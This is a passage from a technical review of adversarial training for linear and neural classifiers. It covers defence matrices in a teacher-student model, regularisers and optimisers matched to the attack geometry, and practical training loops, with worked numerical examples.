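The calculations so far assumed a known distribution, but a real defender has a finite training set and chooses the perturbations used in adversarial training. The defence matrix D sets the shape of these perturbations. Tanner and colleagues built a model in which D, the attack matrix A and the data covariance Σ can all differ, and worked out how the choice of D affects accuracy and robustness.

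### The teacher-student model

Inputs in this model come from a single normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. A "teacher" with true weights θ₀ labels each input x by the sign of θ₀·x/√d plus normal noise with standard deviation τ, where d is the number of features. The "student", a linear classifier with weights w, must learn this rule from n labelled examples.

The student's loss on an example is

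g( y(w·x)/√d − εₜ√(wᵀDw)/√d ),

where g is the logistic loss and εₜ is the training budget. Training minimises the sum of these losses plus a small ℓ2 penalty. The second term is the dual-norm formula for the worst perturbation. Adversarial training subtracts this same amount from every example's margin, y(w·x)/√d, and the student can reduce it by moving weight to directions where D is small. For small training budgets, Tanner and colleagues show that this is roughly the same as ordinary training with added penalties on √(wᵀDw) and wᵀDw.

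The paper studies the limit in which n and d both grow while their ratio, α = n/d, stays fixed. In this limit, differences between random training sets average out, and four numbers describe the trained student. The paper calls the fourth number A, but this report calls it S because A denotes the attack matrix here.

| Quantity | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| m | θ₀ᵀΣw/d | how closely the student's score follows the teacher's |
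| q | wᵀΣw/d | variance of the student's score |
| P | wᵀDw/d | how heavily training penalises the student's weights |
| S | wᵀAw/d | how far the attacker can move the score |

A system of eight equations gives these numbers without any training. The predicted errors agree well with simulations that use only 1,000 features.

The clean error depends on the angle between student and teacher:

clean error = (1/π)·arccos( m/√((ρ + τ²)q) ),

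where ρ = θ₀ᵀΣθ₀/d is the variance of the teacher's score before noise. An attacker with budget ε can move the student's score by ε√(S/q) of its standard deviations. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the student classifies correctly with a score closer to zero than that. P does not appear in either formula, because the defence affects the errors only through the weights it produces.

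The decision boundary runs through the region where inputs are most common. The attacker can therefore always push some inputs across it, and robust error stays above zero however much data the student has. This setting is very different from photographs whose classes are well separated.

### One type of feature

Tanner and colleagues prove that when every feature has the same variance, and the attack and the defence both treat all features alike, adversarial training changes the clean and robust errors by at most a constant divided by α, for large α. Its effect on both errors therefore approaches zero as the amount of data grows.

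The reason is easiest to see from the trained weights. With unlimited data, the paper's equations imply that w points in the direction

(Σ + λD)⁻¹Σθ₀,

where λ grows with the training budget. This is the formula for robust regression from the previous section, with D in place of A. If D is proportional to Σ, so that the defence and data geometries match, the result is a multiple of θ₀ for every λ. Adversarial training then only shortens the weights, which leaves a classifier's answers unchanged. With one type of feature, D and Σ are both multiples of the identity matrix, so they always match.

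The proposition is stated for every training budget, but it fails for very large ones. If all the variances and defence entries are 1 and the labels have no noise, the trained weights are exactly zero once εₜ exceeds √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, so the student has no direction.

The simulations with one type of feature also separate the effects of usefulness and robustness. In two of the settings, the features are equally useful, but their variance is 0.5 in one and 2 in the other. With an attack budget of 0.2, the formulas give both settings a limiting clean error of 1.6%. The limiting boundary error falls from 20.7% at the smaller variance to 9.7% at the larger, because the same perturbation is smaller relative to the spread of the data.

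### Moving the defence between two blocks

The defence matters more when some features are more robust than others. Tanner and colleagues divide the features into a robust block with high variance and a non-robust block with low variance. (Their prose swaps the symbols for the attack and defence on each block, but the equations make the roles clear.) With unlimited data, training multiplies the true weights in a block by

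1/(1 + λ × defence entry / variance).

A uniform defence, D = I, already shrinks the non-robust block more than the robust block, because the non-robust block has smaller variance. Moving some of the defence from the robust block to the non-robust block increases this difference in shrinkage.

For an attacker who treats both blocks alike, the paper proves that shifting the defence towards the non-robust block lowers boundary error and raises clean error if that block has already shrunk at least as much as the robust one. Boundary error falls because the student relies less on the features that the attacker can exploit, but clean error rises because its weights move further from the teacher's.

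A modified version of the two-feature problem can illustrate this. The variances are still 1 and 0.0625, but all the inputs are centred at zero and the label is the sign of 2x₁ + 8x₂, without noise. Each feature stands for a block, and both contribute equally to the true score. The next table shows the errors under an ℓ2 attack as the defence shrinks the weight on x₂.

| Weights | Clean error | Robust error, ε = 0.02 | Robust error, ε = 0.1 | Robust error, ε = 0.3 |
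|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 8) | 0% | 4.7% | 22.9% | 61.8% |
| (2, 6) | 4.5% | 6.8% | 20.1% | 55.2% |
| (2, 4) | 10.2% | 11.9% | 20.0% | 45.4% |
| (2, 2) | 17.2% | 18.3% | 23.2% | 37.3% |
| (2, 0) | 25.0% | 25.8% | 29.1% | 38.2% |

The best weights depend on the attack budget. If the current weights are (2, 6), shifting more defence to x₂ hurts when ε is 0.02 but clearly helps when ε is 0.3.

Tanner and colleagues claim nearly the opposite. They give an inequality for when the shift lowers robust error as well as boundary error, and say it always holds if the attack budget is small enough. This can't be right for a shift towards the non-robust block. With an attack budget of zero, robust error equals clean error, which rises according to the same proposition. By continuity, robust error must also rise for very small budgets.

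The proposition seems to have a sign error. As printed, it shifts defence from the non-robust block to the robust one. That shift helps when the attack budget is small, because the change moves the student back towards the teacher. The inequality also omits how quickly the shift changes the student's angle and the attacker's reach, both of which affect the result. For a fixed training budget, moving defence to the non-robust block lowers robust error only if the attack budget is large enough.

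Their simulations compare three defences against a uniform attack. One favours the robust block, one favours the non-robust block, and one is uniform. Defences that protect the non-robust block more have higher clean error and lower boundary error when data are plentiful. Robust error, the sum of the two, does not consistently rise or fall.

The simulations probably understate how much accuracy a model loses by defending non-robust features. In the listed settings, the true weights are the same size in both blocks, but the variances are 5 and 0.2. If the blocks are of equal size, the robust one is therefore 25 times as useful by the paper's definition, although the figure's caption describes them as equally useful. A student that ignored the non-robust block would have a clean error of about 6%, compared with 25% if the blocks were equally useful.

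The paper also analyses training that saves compute by taking a single step of length εₜ along Dw/‖w‖₂ instead of finding the worst perturbation. The patterns are similar, but the three defences differ more. We should expect the larger differences because the single step leaves the ellipsoid if w lies mostly in directions with large entries in D. Training then penalises those directions more than the stated budget allows.

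### When uniform defence works well

Tanner and colleagues describe uniform protection as "an inherently effective defence mechanism". It acts mostly on the non-robust features, and the defender doesn't need to identify them. However, the attack in their two-block simulations and in the proposition is uniform too, so the defence also has the advantage of matching it.

With unlimited data, the match between defence and attack is enough to explain the uniform defence's success. The robust error of a linear student depends on its alignment with the teacher, the variance of its score and the size of wᵀAw. For all but very strong attacks, the weights that best balance these three quantities have the direction (Σ + λA)⁻¹Σθ₀ for some λ. Training with D = A and a well-chosen budget produces these weights. A uniform defence is therefore ideal against a uniform attacker, but there is no reason to expect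 it to be ideal against others.

For example, suppose the attacker uses the covariance ellipsoid, A = Σ, with a budget of 0.29. In the modified two-feature problem, this attack harms the classifier with weights (2, 8) as much as the ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.1, so robust error is 23%. A uniform defence strong enough to change the weights to (2, 4) is worse than no defence against this attacker, because it raises clean error from 0% to 10% and robust error from 23% to 25%.

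Whether a defence is uniform also depends on the features' units. If we rescale every feature to unit variance, as many people do before training, a uniform defence on the rescaled features is the same as D = Σ on the original ones. With unlimited data, this defence leaves the student's direction unchanged. A uniform defence on the original features gives a different classifier.

There is a better argument for uniform defence when the shape of the attack is unknown. Suppose we know only the trace of A, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. An attacker who can choose any such matrix does the most damage by putting the whole trace in the direction of w. The damage is then proportional to ‖w‖₂, as it is under an ℓ2 attack, so uniform defence is the right precaution. But if the trace is d, this attacker can do √d times as much damage as a uniform attack with the same ε, so the training budget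 must be √d times as large.

### Directions that cost nothing to defend

Some directions have no true weight, so a student can stop using them without losing any accuracy. Tanner and colleagues explain this with an attacker who can move inputs only along v = θ₀ + u, where u is perpendicular to θ₀. The damage to the student's score is proportional to

|w·θ₀ + w·u|.

The teacher gives u no weight, so the student can reduce w·u to zero without moving away from the teacher. Training with D = uuᵀ pushes w·u toward zero. The first term is different, because reducing w·θ₀ relative to the length of w also makes the student less accurate.

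This argument is only a guide, since the paper's theorem requires A and D to be invertible and chosen independently of θ₀. Also, a slightly negative w·u would be slightly better than zero, because it would cancel part of the damage along θ₀, though it would reduce clean accuracy somewhat. Training with D = A would exploit this.

The paper tests both cases numerically with D = A, 100 training examples per feature, and two blocks containing 1% and 99% of the features. When the attack mostly targets directions perpendicular to the teacher, a large enough training budget removes the boundary error, so robust error falls to match clean error. When the attack targets the teacher's own direction, robust error first falls and then rises as the training budget grows, so the defender has to tune the budget, for example by cross-validation.

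With unlimited data, the first kind of attack would not need a defence, because ordinary training would give zero weight to any direction that has zero weight in the teacher. The vulnerability comes from estimation noise in a finite training set. A small worked example shows how serious this can be.

We can add 100 features of pure noise, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, to the original two-feature problem with its two separate classes. If we know Σ but estimate μ from 1,000 examples, then use the weights Σ⁻¹μ, the weights on the noise features have a combined length of about 32 on average, compared with 8.2 for the weights (2, 8). Clean error rises only from 0.23% to 0.25% because the noise features vary so little. But robust error under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5 rises from 8.5% to 99.8%.

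A defence that forces the noise weights to zero brings robust error back to 8.5% and slightly improves clean accuracy. Ordinary training would need about a million examples to do nearly as well. Finding the noise directions is therefore one of the most valuable things a defender can do, but on a finite training set, a direction with no true weight can look the same as one with a small true weight.

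### Tests on two image datasets

Tanner and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on principal components of real images. They used the first 2,500 components to separate cars from trucks on CIFAR-10, and the first 500 to separate odd-numbered from even-numbered classes on Fashion-MNIST.

They first trained without a defence and gave each component a robustness score. They then used a cutoff to divide the components into robust and non-robust groups, and attacked each group separately. The next table shows the robust error, with the boundary error in brackets.

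| Components attacked | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.45% (4.20%) | 6.35% (2.39%) |
| Robust only | 22.30% (0.05%) | 4.27% (0.31%) |
| Non-robust only | 26.45% (4.20%) | 5.95% (1.99%) |

The non-robust components account for all of the boundary error on CIFAR-10 and most of it on Fashion-MNIST. This is partly by design, because the researchers set the cutoff by hand so that the non-robust group would explain most of the boundary error. The result shows that such a division exists, but it is little evidence that the robustness score could be used to find it without a hand-set cutoff.

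They then compared a uniform defence with two others, in which the entries of D were proportional to each component's variance or to its inverse. They conclude that the uniform and inverse defences work well compared with the proportional one. The clean errors are informative too:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean error | Fashion-MNIST clean error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.25% | 3.96% |
| Uniform | 19.50% | 3.95% |
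| Proportional to variance | 22.10% | 3.91% |
| Inverse to variance | 19.65% | 3.92% |

The proportional defence barely changes clean error on either dataset. This agrees with the theory, because D is then proportional to the data covariance and mostly shrinks the weights.

On CIFAR-10, the other two defences improve clean accuracy by almost three points, although in theory, with unlimited data, defending non-robust features should reduce it. The likely reason is a shortage of data. The full training set has 10,000 images of cars and trucks, or four per component, and the undefended classifier overfits, with a training error of 7.49% and a test error of 22.25%. The defence limits overfitting by shrinking the weights on low-variance components. Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training images, or 120 per component, and the defences change its clean error by at most 0.05 points, or about five test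 images.

These tests do not settle the question about uniform defence. The paper does not specify the shape of the attack used to compare the three defences. A fair test would repeat the comparison with several attack matrices, including one proportional to the covariance.

### How the tradeoff depends on the amount of data

The CIFAR-10 result closely parallels earlier work on regression. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) analyses ℓ2 attacks on data whose features are independent and have equal variance, as the number of examples and the number of parameters grow in proportion.

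They find that adversarial training lowers clean risk when there are fewer examples than parameters and raises it when examples are plentiful. In the first case, the student can fit the training labels exactly, including their noise, and adversarial training shrinks the weights that do this. In the second, the ordinary estimate is already accurate, so shrinking it mostly adds error. This is consistent with what Tsipras and colleagues saw on MNIST, where adversarial training raised clean accuracy only when data were scarce.

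In ordinary regression, risk can rise to a peak as the number of parameters approaches the number of examples, then fall as the model grows further. This pattern, called double descent, also appears under adversarial training, but where the peak falls depends on the training budget. In this model, risk is lowest when there are more examples than parameters.

Javanmard and colleagues also calculate the best possible tradeoff curve between clean and robust risk. Every model on this curve scales down the true weights θ₀ to θ₀/(1 + γ), where γ depends on the attack budget, the noise and the importance given to clean risk. As the amount of data per parameter grows, the tradeoffs achieved by adversarial training with different budgets get closer to this curve.

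So the tradeoff in regression remains with unlimited data, even when there is only one type of feature. Tanner and colleagues say that their one-type proposition covers this setting. It covers the same input distribution and attack, but it does not cover squared error, which depends on the length of the weights as well as their direction.

The more recent *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* extends these results to penalties other than ℓ2. *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* (Xing, 2025) studies a two-stage method that uses generated data. The first stage has similar numbers of examples and features, and the second has far more examples than features. With a moderately strong attack, a two-layer network predicts about as well as a linear model with a particular ℓ2 penalty. This gives some reason to think the linear results apply to simple networks,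 at least in regression.

### Attacks that change the true label

As in the original two-feature problem, much of the robust error in the teacher-student model comes from perturbations that change the true label. In the modified problem, such perturbations cause all of the 22.9% robust error of the weights (2, 8) at ε = 0.1. The weights (2, 4) have a lower robust error because they are less sensitive to these perturbations, but as a result they misclassify 10.2% of unperturbed inputs.

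In an appendix, Tanner and colleagues address this with a class-preserving error, which allows only perturbations that leave the teacher's label unchanged. If the full perturbation would cross the teacher's boundary, the attacker stops just short of the boundary. A student identical to the teacher then has no boundary error.

In their simulations, this error starts close to clean error when data are scarce, falls as the training set grows, and reaches a lower minimum than ordinary robust error. Robust error stays high because, as the student approaches the teacher, more of the successful attacks cross the teacher's boundary as well as the student's. Under the class-preserving measure, a student with unlimited data and noise-free labels should copy the teacher. The accuracy lost by defending label-relevant directions in this model therefore depends on counting changes of class as errors.

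The measure still leaves a problem when data are limited, because the student's boundary then differs from the teacher's and an attacker can move inputs into the gap without changing their true class. *On the existence of consistent adversarial attacks in high-dimensional linear classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) proposes an error measure to separate true adversarial attacks from mistakes caused by limited data or an inadequate model. Using the class-preserving error requires the true labels of perturbed inputs, which are available in a simulation. For real images, a defender would need human labels or an estimate such as Projected Displacement.

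## Choosing the regulariser and the optimiser to fit the attack

A model's weights depend on the regulariser and the optimiser as well as the defence matrix. When several classifiers fit the training data equally well, a penalty on the weights determines which one training produces. Without a penalty, the result depends on the optimiser and may be much easier to attack than the others.

### Why the dual norm is the natural penalty

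Penalising the dual norm of w penalises how far the attacker can move a linear score. The penalty is wᵀAw or its square root for an ellipsoidal attack, the ℓ1 norm of the weights for an ℓ∞ attack, and the largest singular value of the weight matrix for a nuclear-norm attack.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved an exact version of this link. A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)). Suppose someone may perturb the training examples, but the lengths of all the perturbations together may not exceed c. If no linear classifier separates the two classes, minimising the worst possible loss is the same as minimising

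ordinary loss + c × (dual norm of w).

The proof uses the fact that when the classes aren't separable, every classifier misclassifies some example. The hinge loss on that example rises at its maximum rate of 1, so an attacker who uses the whole budget there adds exactly c times the dual norm. Spreading the budget over several examples can't add more, because the hinge loss never rises faster than that. If the classes are separable, the attacker may have to use part of the budget before the loss starts to rise, so the penalised loss is only an upper bound. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) lists similar equivalences for regression with ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties.

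Xu and colleagues also suggest choosing the norm when nobody has specified an attack by splitting the training set in half, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and finding the directions in which the disturbance is largest. This measures how ordinary examples differ from one another, so it produces something like the data covariance and has the same weakness against attackers whose inputs don't need to look typical.

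In the two-feature problem with unlimited data, adding a penalty on wᵀAw to ordinary training gives weights in the direction (Σ + λA)⁻¹μ, where λ is set by the strength of the penalty. Weights in this direction give the best compromises between clean and robust error. With the right penalty strength, training therefore achieves the lowest possible robust error against an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 without using adversarial examples. But this classifier is less robust to the covariance ellipse than the unpenalised one, so a penalty fitted to the wrong attack can be worse than no penalty.

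### A penalty is not adversarial training

Write mᵢ for the margin of training example i and g for the loss. For a linear model, the two methods minimise different sums:

- penalty: Σ g(mᵢ) + c × (dual norm of w)
- adversarial training: Σ g(mᵢ − ε × (dual norm of w))

In the second sum, every example has its own attacker with a full budget. Xu and colleagues consider this too conservative, because m examples with a budget of c each have a total budget of mc. The objection is fair if the perturbations are noise, but the second sum is the right one for an attacker who can alter every input at test time, because that attacker has no budget shared across inputs.

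With the hinge loss, an example adds nothing to the adversarial training loss if the model still classifies it with sufficient margin after the attack. When data are scarce, many weight vectors meet this condition on every training example, and only the penalty distinguishes between them. Tanner and colleagues therefore keep an ℓ2 penalty in their model alongside the adversarial term, which raises the question of whether ℓ2 is the right penalty.

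### Exact errors for pairs of attack and penalty

Vilucchio and colleagues adversarially train a linear student in the teacher-student model, with a penalty of a chosen shape, and derive its clean and robust errors in the limit of many features and examples. Their equations cover any pairing of an ℓp attack with an ℓr penalty, Σ|wᵢ|^r, and of an ellipsoid attack with a quadratic penalty, wᵀBw, where B has the same eigenvectors as the matrix that defines the ellipsoid.

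The equations have no closed solution, so the paper adds a cruder bound that shows why the penalty matters. Robust test error exceeds a robust training error by at most a complexity term and a small statistical correction. The complexity term has two parts. One would be there without an attack. The other is

(ε / 2√n) × (the largest dual norm of any w that the penalty allows),

where n is the number of training examples. For an ellipsoid attack and a quadratic penalty, the second part is proportional to the largest value of √(aᵢ/bᵢ), where aᵢ and bᵢ are the eigenvalues of A and B. Setting B = A makes all these ratios equal. The paper writes this choice as Σ_w = Σ_δ⁻¹, because its Σ_δ is A⁻¹. In either notation, the student should pay most for weight in the directions where the attacker can move farthest.

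In the paper's test case, the features form two equal blocks, and the attack matrix has entries 2.5 times as large in the first block as in the second. All penalties have the same trace. By the formula, the attack part of the bound is 20% larger for a plain ℓ2 penalty than for B = A, and 58% larger for the inverted penalty, B proportional to A⁻¹. But the other part of the bound is about 11% larger for B = A than for ℓ2, because the inputs have equal variance in every direction. The bound is therefore lower with ℓ2 for very small attack budgets and lower with B = A for larger ones.

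The paper checks its exact predictions against simulations with 1,000 features, averaged over ten random datasets. In the two-block case, the matched penalty has the lowest robust error of the three penalties, and its advantage grows with the attack budget. This result also suggests that the inverted matrix in one of the paper's theorems is a misprint.

For ℓ∞ attacks, the results depend on both the budget ε and α, the number of examples per feature. When the strength of each penalty is tuned separately, ℓ1 beats ℓ2 if α is small and ε is large. The paper's budgets are in rescaled units. Its formulas imply that, with 1,000 features, a budget of 0.2 lets the attacker change each feature by only about 0.006 standard deviations.

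ℓ1 wins here because of boundary error, which approaches zero for the ℓ1 penalty as the data run out but not for ℓ2 or ℓ3. An ℓ∞ attacker can move the score by ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ of its standard deviations. If the student uses k features with equal weights, this ratio of norms is √k, so a student that uses few features offers the attacker little to work with. If the weights instead follow a normal distribution over all 1,000 features, the ratio is about 25. At the budget of 0.2, the attacker can then move the score by 0.16 standard deviations, which adds about 6 points of boundary error to a student that is otherwise guessing.

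With the smallest samples, though, clean error approaches 50% whatever the penalty, so the student is effectively guessing. The advantage of ℓ1 there is that an attacker cannot raise the error much further. The comparison is more useful in practice at α = 1, where Vilucchio and colleagues vary the exponent r continuously. With no attack, they expect r = 2 to be best for these Gaussian data. As the attack budget grows, the best exponent moves smoothly from 2 to 1, so neither standard penalty is optimal for intermediate budgets. For other attacks, the best exponent also approaches the dual one, which is 3 for an ℓ3/2 attack.

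### When the dual norm is the wrong penalty

Both parts of the complexity bound shrink as 1/√n, so the shape of the penalty matters less as data accumulate.

The dual norm can also be the wrong choice of penalty when data are scarce. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) compare the bounds for ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties under ℓ∞ attacks, and point out that the bounds also depend on the size of the true weights. An ℓ1 penalty has to allow weights as large as the true classifier's, and if that classifier is not sparse, with thousands of nonzero weights instead of a few, its ℓ1 norm is large.

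| True weights | Inputs | Small budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparse | dense | ℓ1 better | ℓ1 better |
| sparse | sparse | similar | ℓ1 better |
| dense | dense | similar | similar |
| dense | sparse | ℓ2 better | ℓ2 better |

The last row plausibly describes text, where a document contains few of the possible words but many words carry a little information about its topic. The ordinary part of the bound then strongly favours ℓ2, and the attack part is about equal for both penalties.

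The table compares upper bounds, and simulations don't always match them. With dense weights and dense inputs, where the table predicts a tie, Tsilivis and colleagues found that a method favouring small ℓ1 norms had a much smaller gap between robust training and test accuracy than one favouring small ℓ2 norms. The difference exceeded 20 points when there were few training examples. Without an attack, the two methods generalised about equally well. Vilucchio and colleagues likewise found that ℓ1 does clearly better at small α, so the table's third row probably understates how well ℓ1 performs.

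### The norm that an optimiser prefers

The methods in that simulation had no explicit penalty and differed only in the optimiser. If the training data are separable, the logistic loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, and the direction in which they grow determines the classifier. Steepest descent methods take the step that lowers the loss fastest for its length, measured in some norm. On separable data, they converge in direction to the classifier with the smallest weights in that norm among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

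*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) combines this known result with the dual-norm formula. The classifier with the smallest norm also withstands the largest perturbations of its training points, measured in the dual norm. Gradient descent is steepest descent in ℓ2, so it gives the greatest robustness to ℓ2 attacks. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, is steepest descent in ℓ1 and gives the greatest robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. Sign descent changes every weight by the same amount and gives the greatest robustness to ℓ1 attacks, even though it uses the same sign rule as an ℓ∞ attack.

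As an illustration, suppose we train on one example from each class of the two-feature problem, (2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5), starting from zero weights with no intercept. The last three columns give the largest perturbation that the two training points withstand.

| Optimiser | Direction of w | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 2.50 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| Gradient descent | (4, 1) | 2.13 | 2.06 | 1.70 |
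| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Each optimiser is best in its own column, as the theory requires, but the theory covers only the training points. On new inputs with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, gradient descent's classifier has a robust error of 5.4% and sign descent's has 4.1%. Sign descent does better by luck, because two training points contain no information about the variances. With more data, a single outlier close to the boundary can determine the classifier.

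An explicit penalty can override the optimiser's effect. Faghri and colleagues show that ordinary training with a dual-norm penalty converges to the same maximally robust classifier as the penalty's strength approaches zero, whereas adversarial training finds that classifier only if the defender trains with the right budget. In their experiments on synthetic data with more features than examples, the differences between optimisers grew with the ratio of features to examples.

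Adversarial training changes which norm wins. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that steepest descent then finds the smallest weights, in the optimiser's norm, that classify every perturbed training point with a margin of at least 1. This is equivalent to minimising a mixture,

(optimiser's norm of w) + λ × (dual norm of the attack),

on the unperturbed points, where λ grows with the budget. In the example above, adversarial training against an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 changes gradient descent's weights from (4, 1) to (7, 1). At 0.5 they become (1, 0), the same as coordinate descent's.

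The choice of optimiser matters most at intermediate attack budgets. In simulations, coordinate descent's lead over gradient descent grew as the budget rose from zero to a quarter of the largest budget at which the training data stay separable. At that largest budget, all optimisers find the same classifier because the attack's norm alone determines it.

The architecture can have the same effect as the optimiser. Suppose we write each weight of a linear model as u² − v² and run gradient descent on u and v. The model can still represent exactly the same classifiers. But for a given weight w, u² + v² is smallest when one of the two is √|w| and the other is zero, and the sum is then |w|. Gradient descent on this model therefore favours a small ℓ1 norm, although the proof guarantees only a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the minimum. In the simulations, it generalised much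 better under ℓ∞ attacks than gradient descent on the plain linear model. In another case, from Faghri and colleagues, gradient descent makes a linear network with one convolutional layer and a final linear layer maximally robust to attacks that limit the size of every Fourier coefficient of the perturbation.

### Muon and the spectral norm

Muon is a recent optimiser for large neural networks that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. Its ideal form sets every nonzero singular value of the update to 1, which is steepest descent in the spectral norm. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) shows that ideal Muon finds the linear classifier with the largest margin in that norm. The spectral norm is dual to the nuclear norm, so a linear image classifier trained this way would withstand the largest possible nuclear-norm perturbations of its training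 images.

In practice, Muon only approximates this step. It divides the gradient by its length plus a small constant, usually 10⁻⁷, and then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that on separable data this version converges to the same direction as gradient descent. Late in training, the gradient becomes much smaller than the constant, so the division rescales it by a nearly fixed factor and leaves it small. The polynomial is almost linear for small inputs, so the update is nearly an ordinary gradient step. The resulting classifier is the one most robust to ℓ2 attacks, not nuclear-norm attacks.

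Few training runs will get near the limit where practical Muon behaves like gradient descent. With the default settings, five applications of the polynomial multiply a small singular value by about 485, so the gradient would have to fall well below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ before the update became linear. For logistic loss and training inputs of length 1, the theorem also requires a learning rate below about 10⁻⁹. The paper does show that we cannot reliably infer an optimiser's limiting norm from its ideal form.

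Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Muon on neural networks in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*. The table shows their results for PreActResNet-18, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 against a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. Robust accuracy is measured over the union of ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls at budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12. SGD is gradient descent on small random batches, and AdamW is a common optimiser that rescales each weight's update separately.

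| Optimiser | Clean, best checkpoint | Robust, best checkpoint | Clean, end of training | Robust, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 79.21% | 40.37% | 81.22% | 35.07% |
| AdamW | 66.26% | 36.53% | 69.98% | 32.38% |
| Muon | 77.48% | 39.27% | 84.81% | 37.83% |

SGD does slightly better than Muon if the defender keeps the checkpoint with the best ℓ∞ robustness, but Muon does better on both measures at the end of training. AdamW does clearly worse than either in the table. Muon had the highest robust accuracy on a wider convolutional network but trailed SGD on vision transformers and on ImageNet.

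These differences are hard to attribute to the spectral norm. Yan and colleagues prove that Muon with weight decay keeps each layer's spectral norm below roughly one divided by the weight decay coefficient, unless the layer starts above that bound. Their coefficient is 0.0005, so the bound is about 2,000 per layer, far too high to guarantee useful robustness. They also tested only ℓp attacks. Testing an adversarially trained network against nuclear-norm attacks would check more directly whether Muon's geometry protects against attacks in its dual norm.

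### Why the rule does not carry over to networks

The linear rule fails even for a network with one hidden layer. Tsilivis and colleagues trained such networks with gradient descent or sign descent to tell the digits 2 and 7 apart on small subsets of MNIST. Without an attack, the choice of optimiser made little difference. With adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set, but sign descent was 4.11 points better on test images, averaged over three runs. In a linear model, sign descent favours robustness to ℓ1 attacks, so it should have done worse here. For convolutional networks on all ten digits, the gap between the optimisers grew with larger budgets and fewer examples. The optimiser still matters more when the task is harder, but a defender can't rely on the linear theory to choose one.

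The effects of explicit penalties are no easier to predict. In a linear model, weakening the right penalty leads to the most robust classifier, but when Faghri and colleagues weakened the penalty in TRADES on CIFAR-10, robustness fell. Their result shows that a very weak penalty cannot replace adversarial training on a real network, but it does not test the theory directly, because TRADES penalises changes in the model's output instead of the size of its weights.

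Vilucchio and colleagues leave non-linear models to future work. These are harder to treat because a network has no single weight vector whose dual norm gives the attacker's reach. To first order, the reach at an input x is ε times the dual norm of the margin's gradient at x, and this gradient varies with x. A penalty on the weights limits the gradient's norm only loosely, through the product of the layers' norms.

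## Training neural networks against structured perturbations

A neural network has no exact formula for its worst perturbation, so the trainer has to search for a damaging perturbation of each example at every update. A weak search can leave the network vulnerable even if the perturbation set closely matches the real attack.

### The training loop

With a structured set, adversarial training goes like this:

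1. Fix the units of the features, estimate the matrix, weights or mask from the training data, and keep them unchanged for the whole run.
2. Draw a batch of examples and decide which ones to perturb.
3. Search the set for a damaging perturbation of each, with steps that suit its shape, such as a step along Ag for an ellipsoid or a Frank–Wolfe step for a nuclear ball.
4. Update the network to lower its loss on the perturbed batch, and return to step 2.
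5. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), attack some held-out examples and save the network if it is the best so far.

Searching for perturbations takes most of the training time. Each attack step needs a gradient, so an update with a ten-step attack takes about eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one. Single-step attacks need much less computation, but training with them can fail suddenly. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares the two on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, under growing ℓ∞ budgets. At the three smaller budgets, a network trained with the single-step method N-FGSM was within about a point of one trained with ten-step PGD. At the largest, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00%, compared with 4.13% for PGD. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the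 network learns to resist the single-step attack but not a longer search. Training against an elongated ellipsoid probably carries the same risk at a smaller average length, because one step has to cover the longest axis.

The mix of clean and perturbed examples affects what the network learns. Erdemir and colleagues perturbed only the positive class (malware, bad credit risks and spammers), since attackers don't disguise harmless files as harmful ones. They also left 10% of the positive examples unperturbed to protect clean accuracy. As a result, about 48% of the training examples in their spam data were perturbed.

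One-sided training can improve detection without making any feature more robust. In the two-feature problem, if only inputs from class +1 are attacked, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the classifier 2x₁ + 8x₂ still detects 91.5% of them. Lowering its threshold from 0 to −2.06 raises this to 98.2% without changing the weights. Clean error rises from 0.23% to 0.90%, because the classifier now classifies more inputs as positive. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the clean accuracy.

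In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) found that 50 epochs of ordinary training before ℓ∞ adversarial training gave higher clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than adversarial training from the start.

The stopping rule matters because networks overfit to the perturbed training examples. In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained a small CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ attacks and measured 62.33% robust accuracy on training images but 52.77% on test images.

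The attack used to pick the checkpoint should be stronger than the one used in training. Jin and colleagues' method adds a penalty on correlations between the network's weights. At one penalty strength, accuracy rose from 52.77% to 54.24% under PGD but fell from 47.1% to 46.5% under AutoAttack, so choosing between those two networks by PGD would have meant picking the less robust one.

### Windows malware

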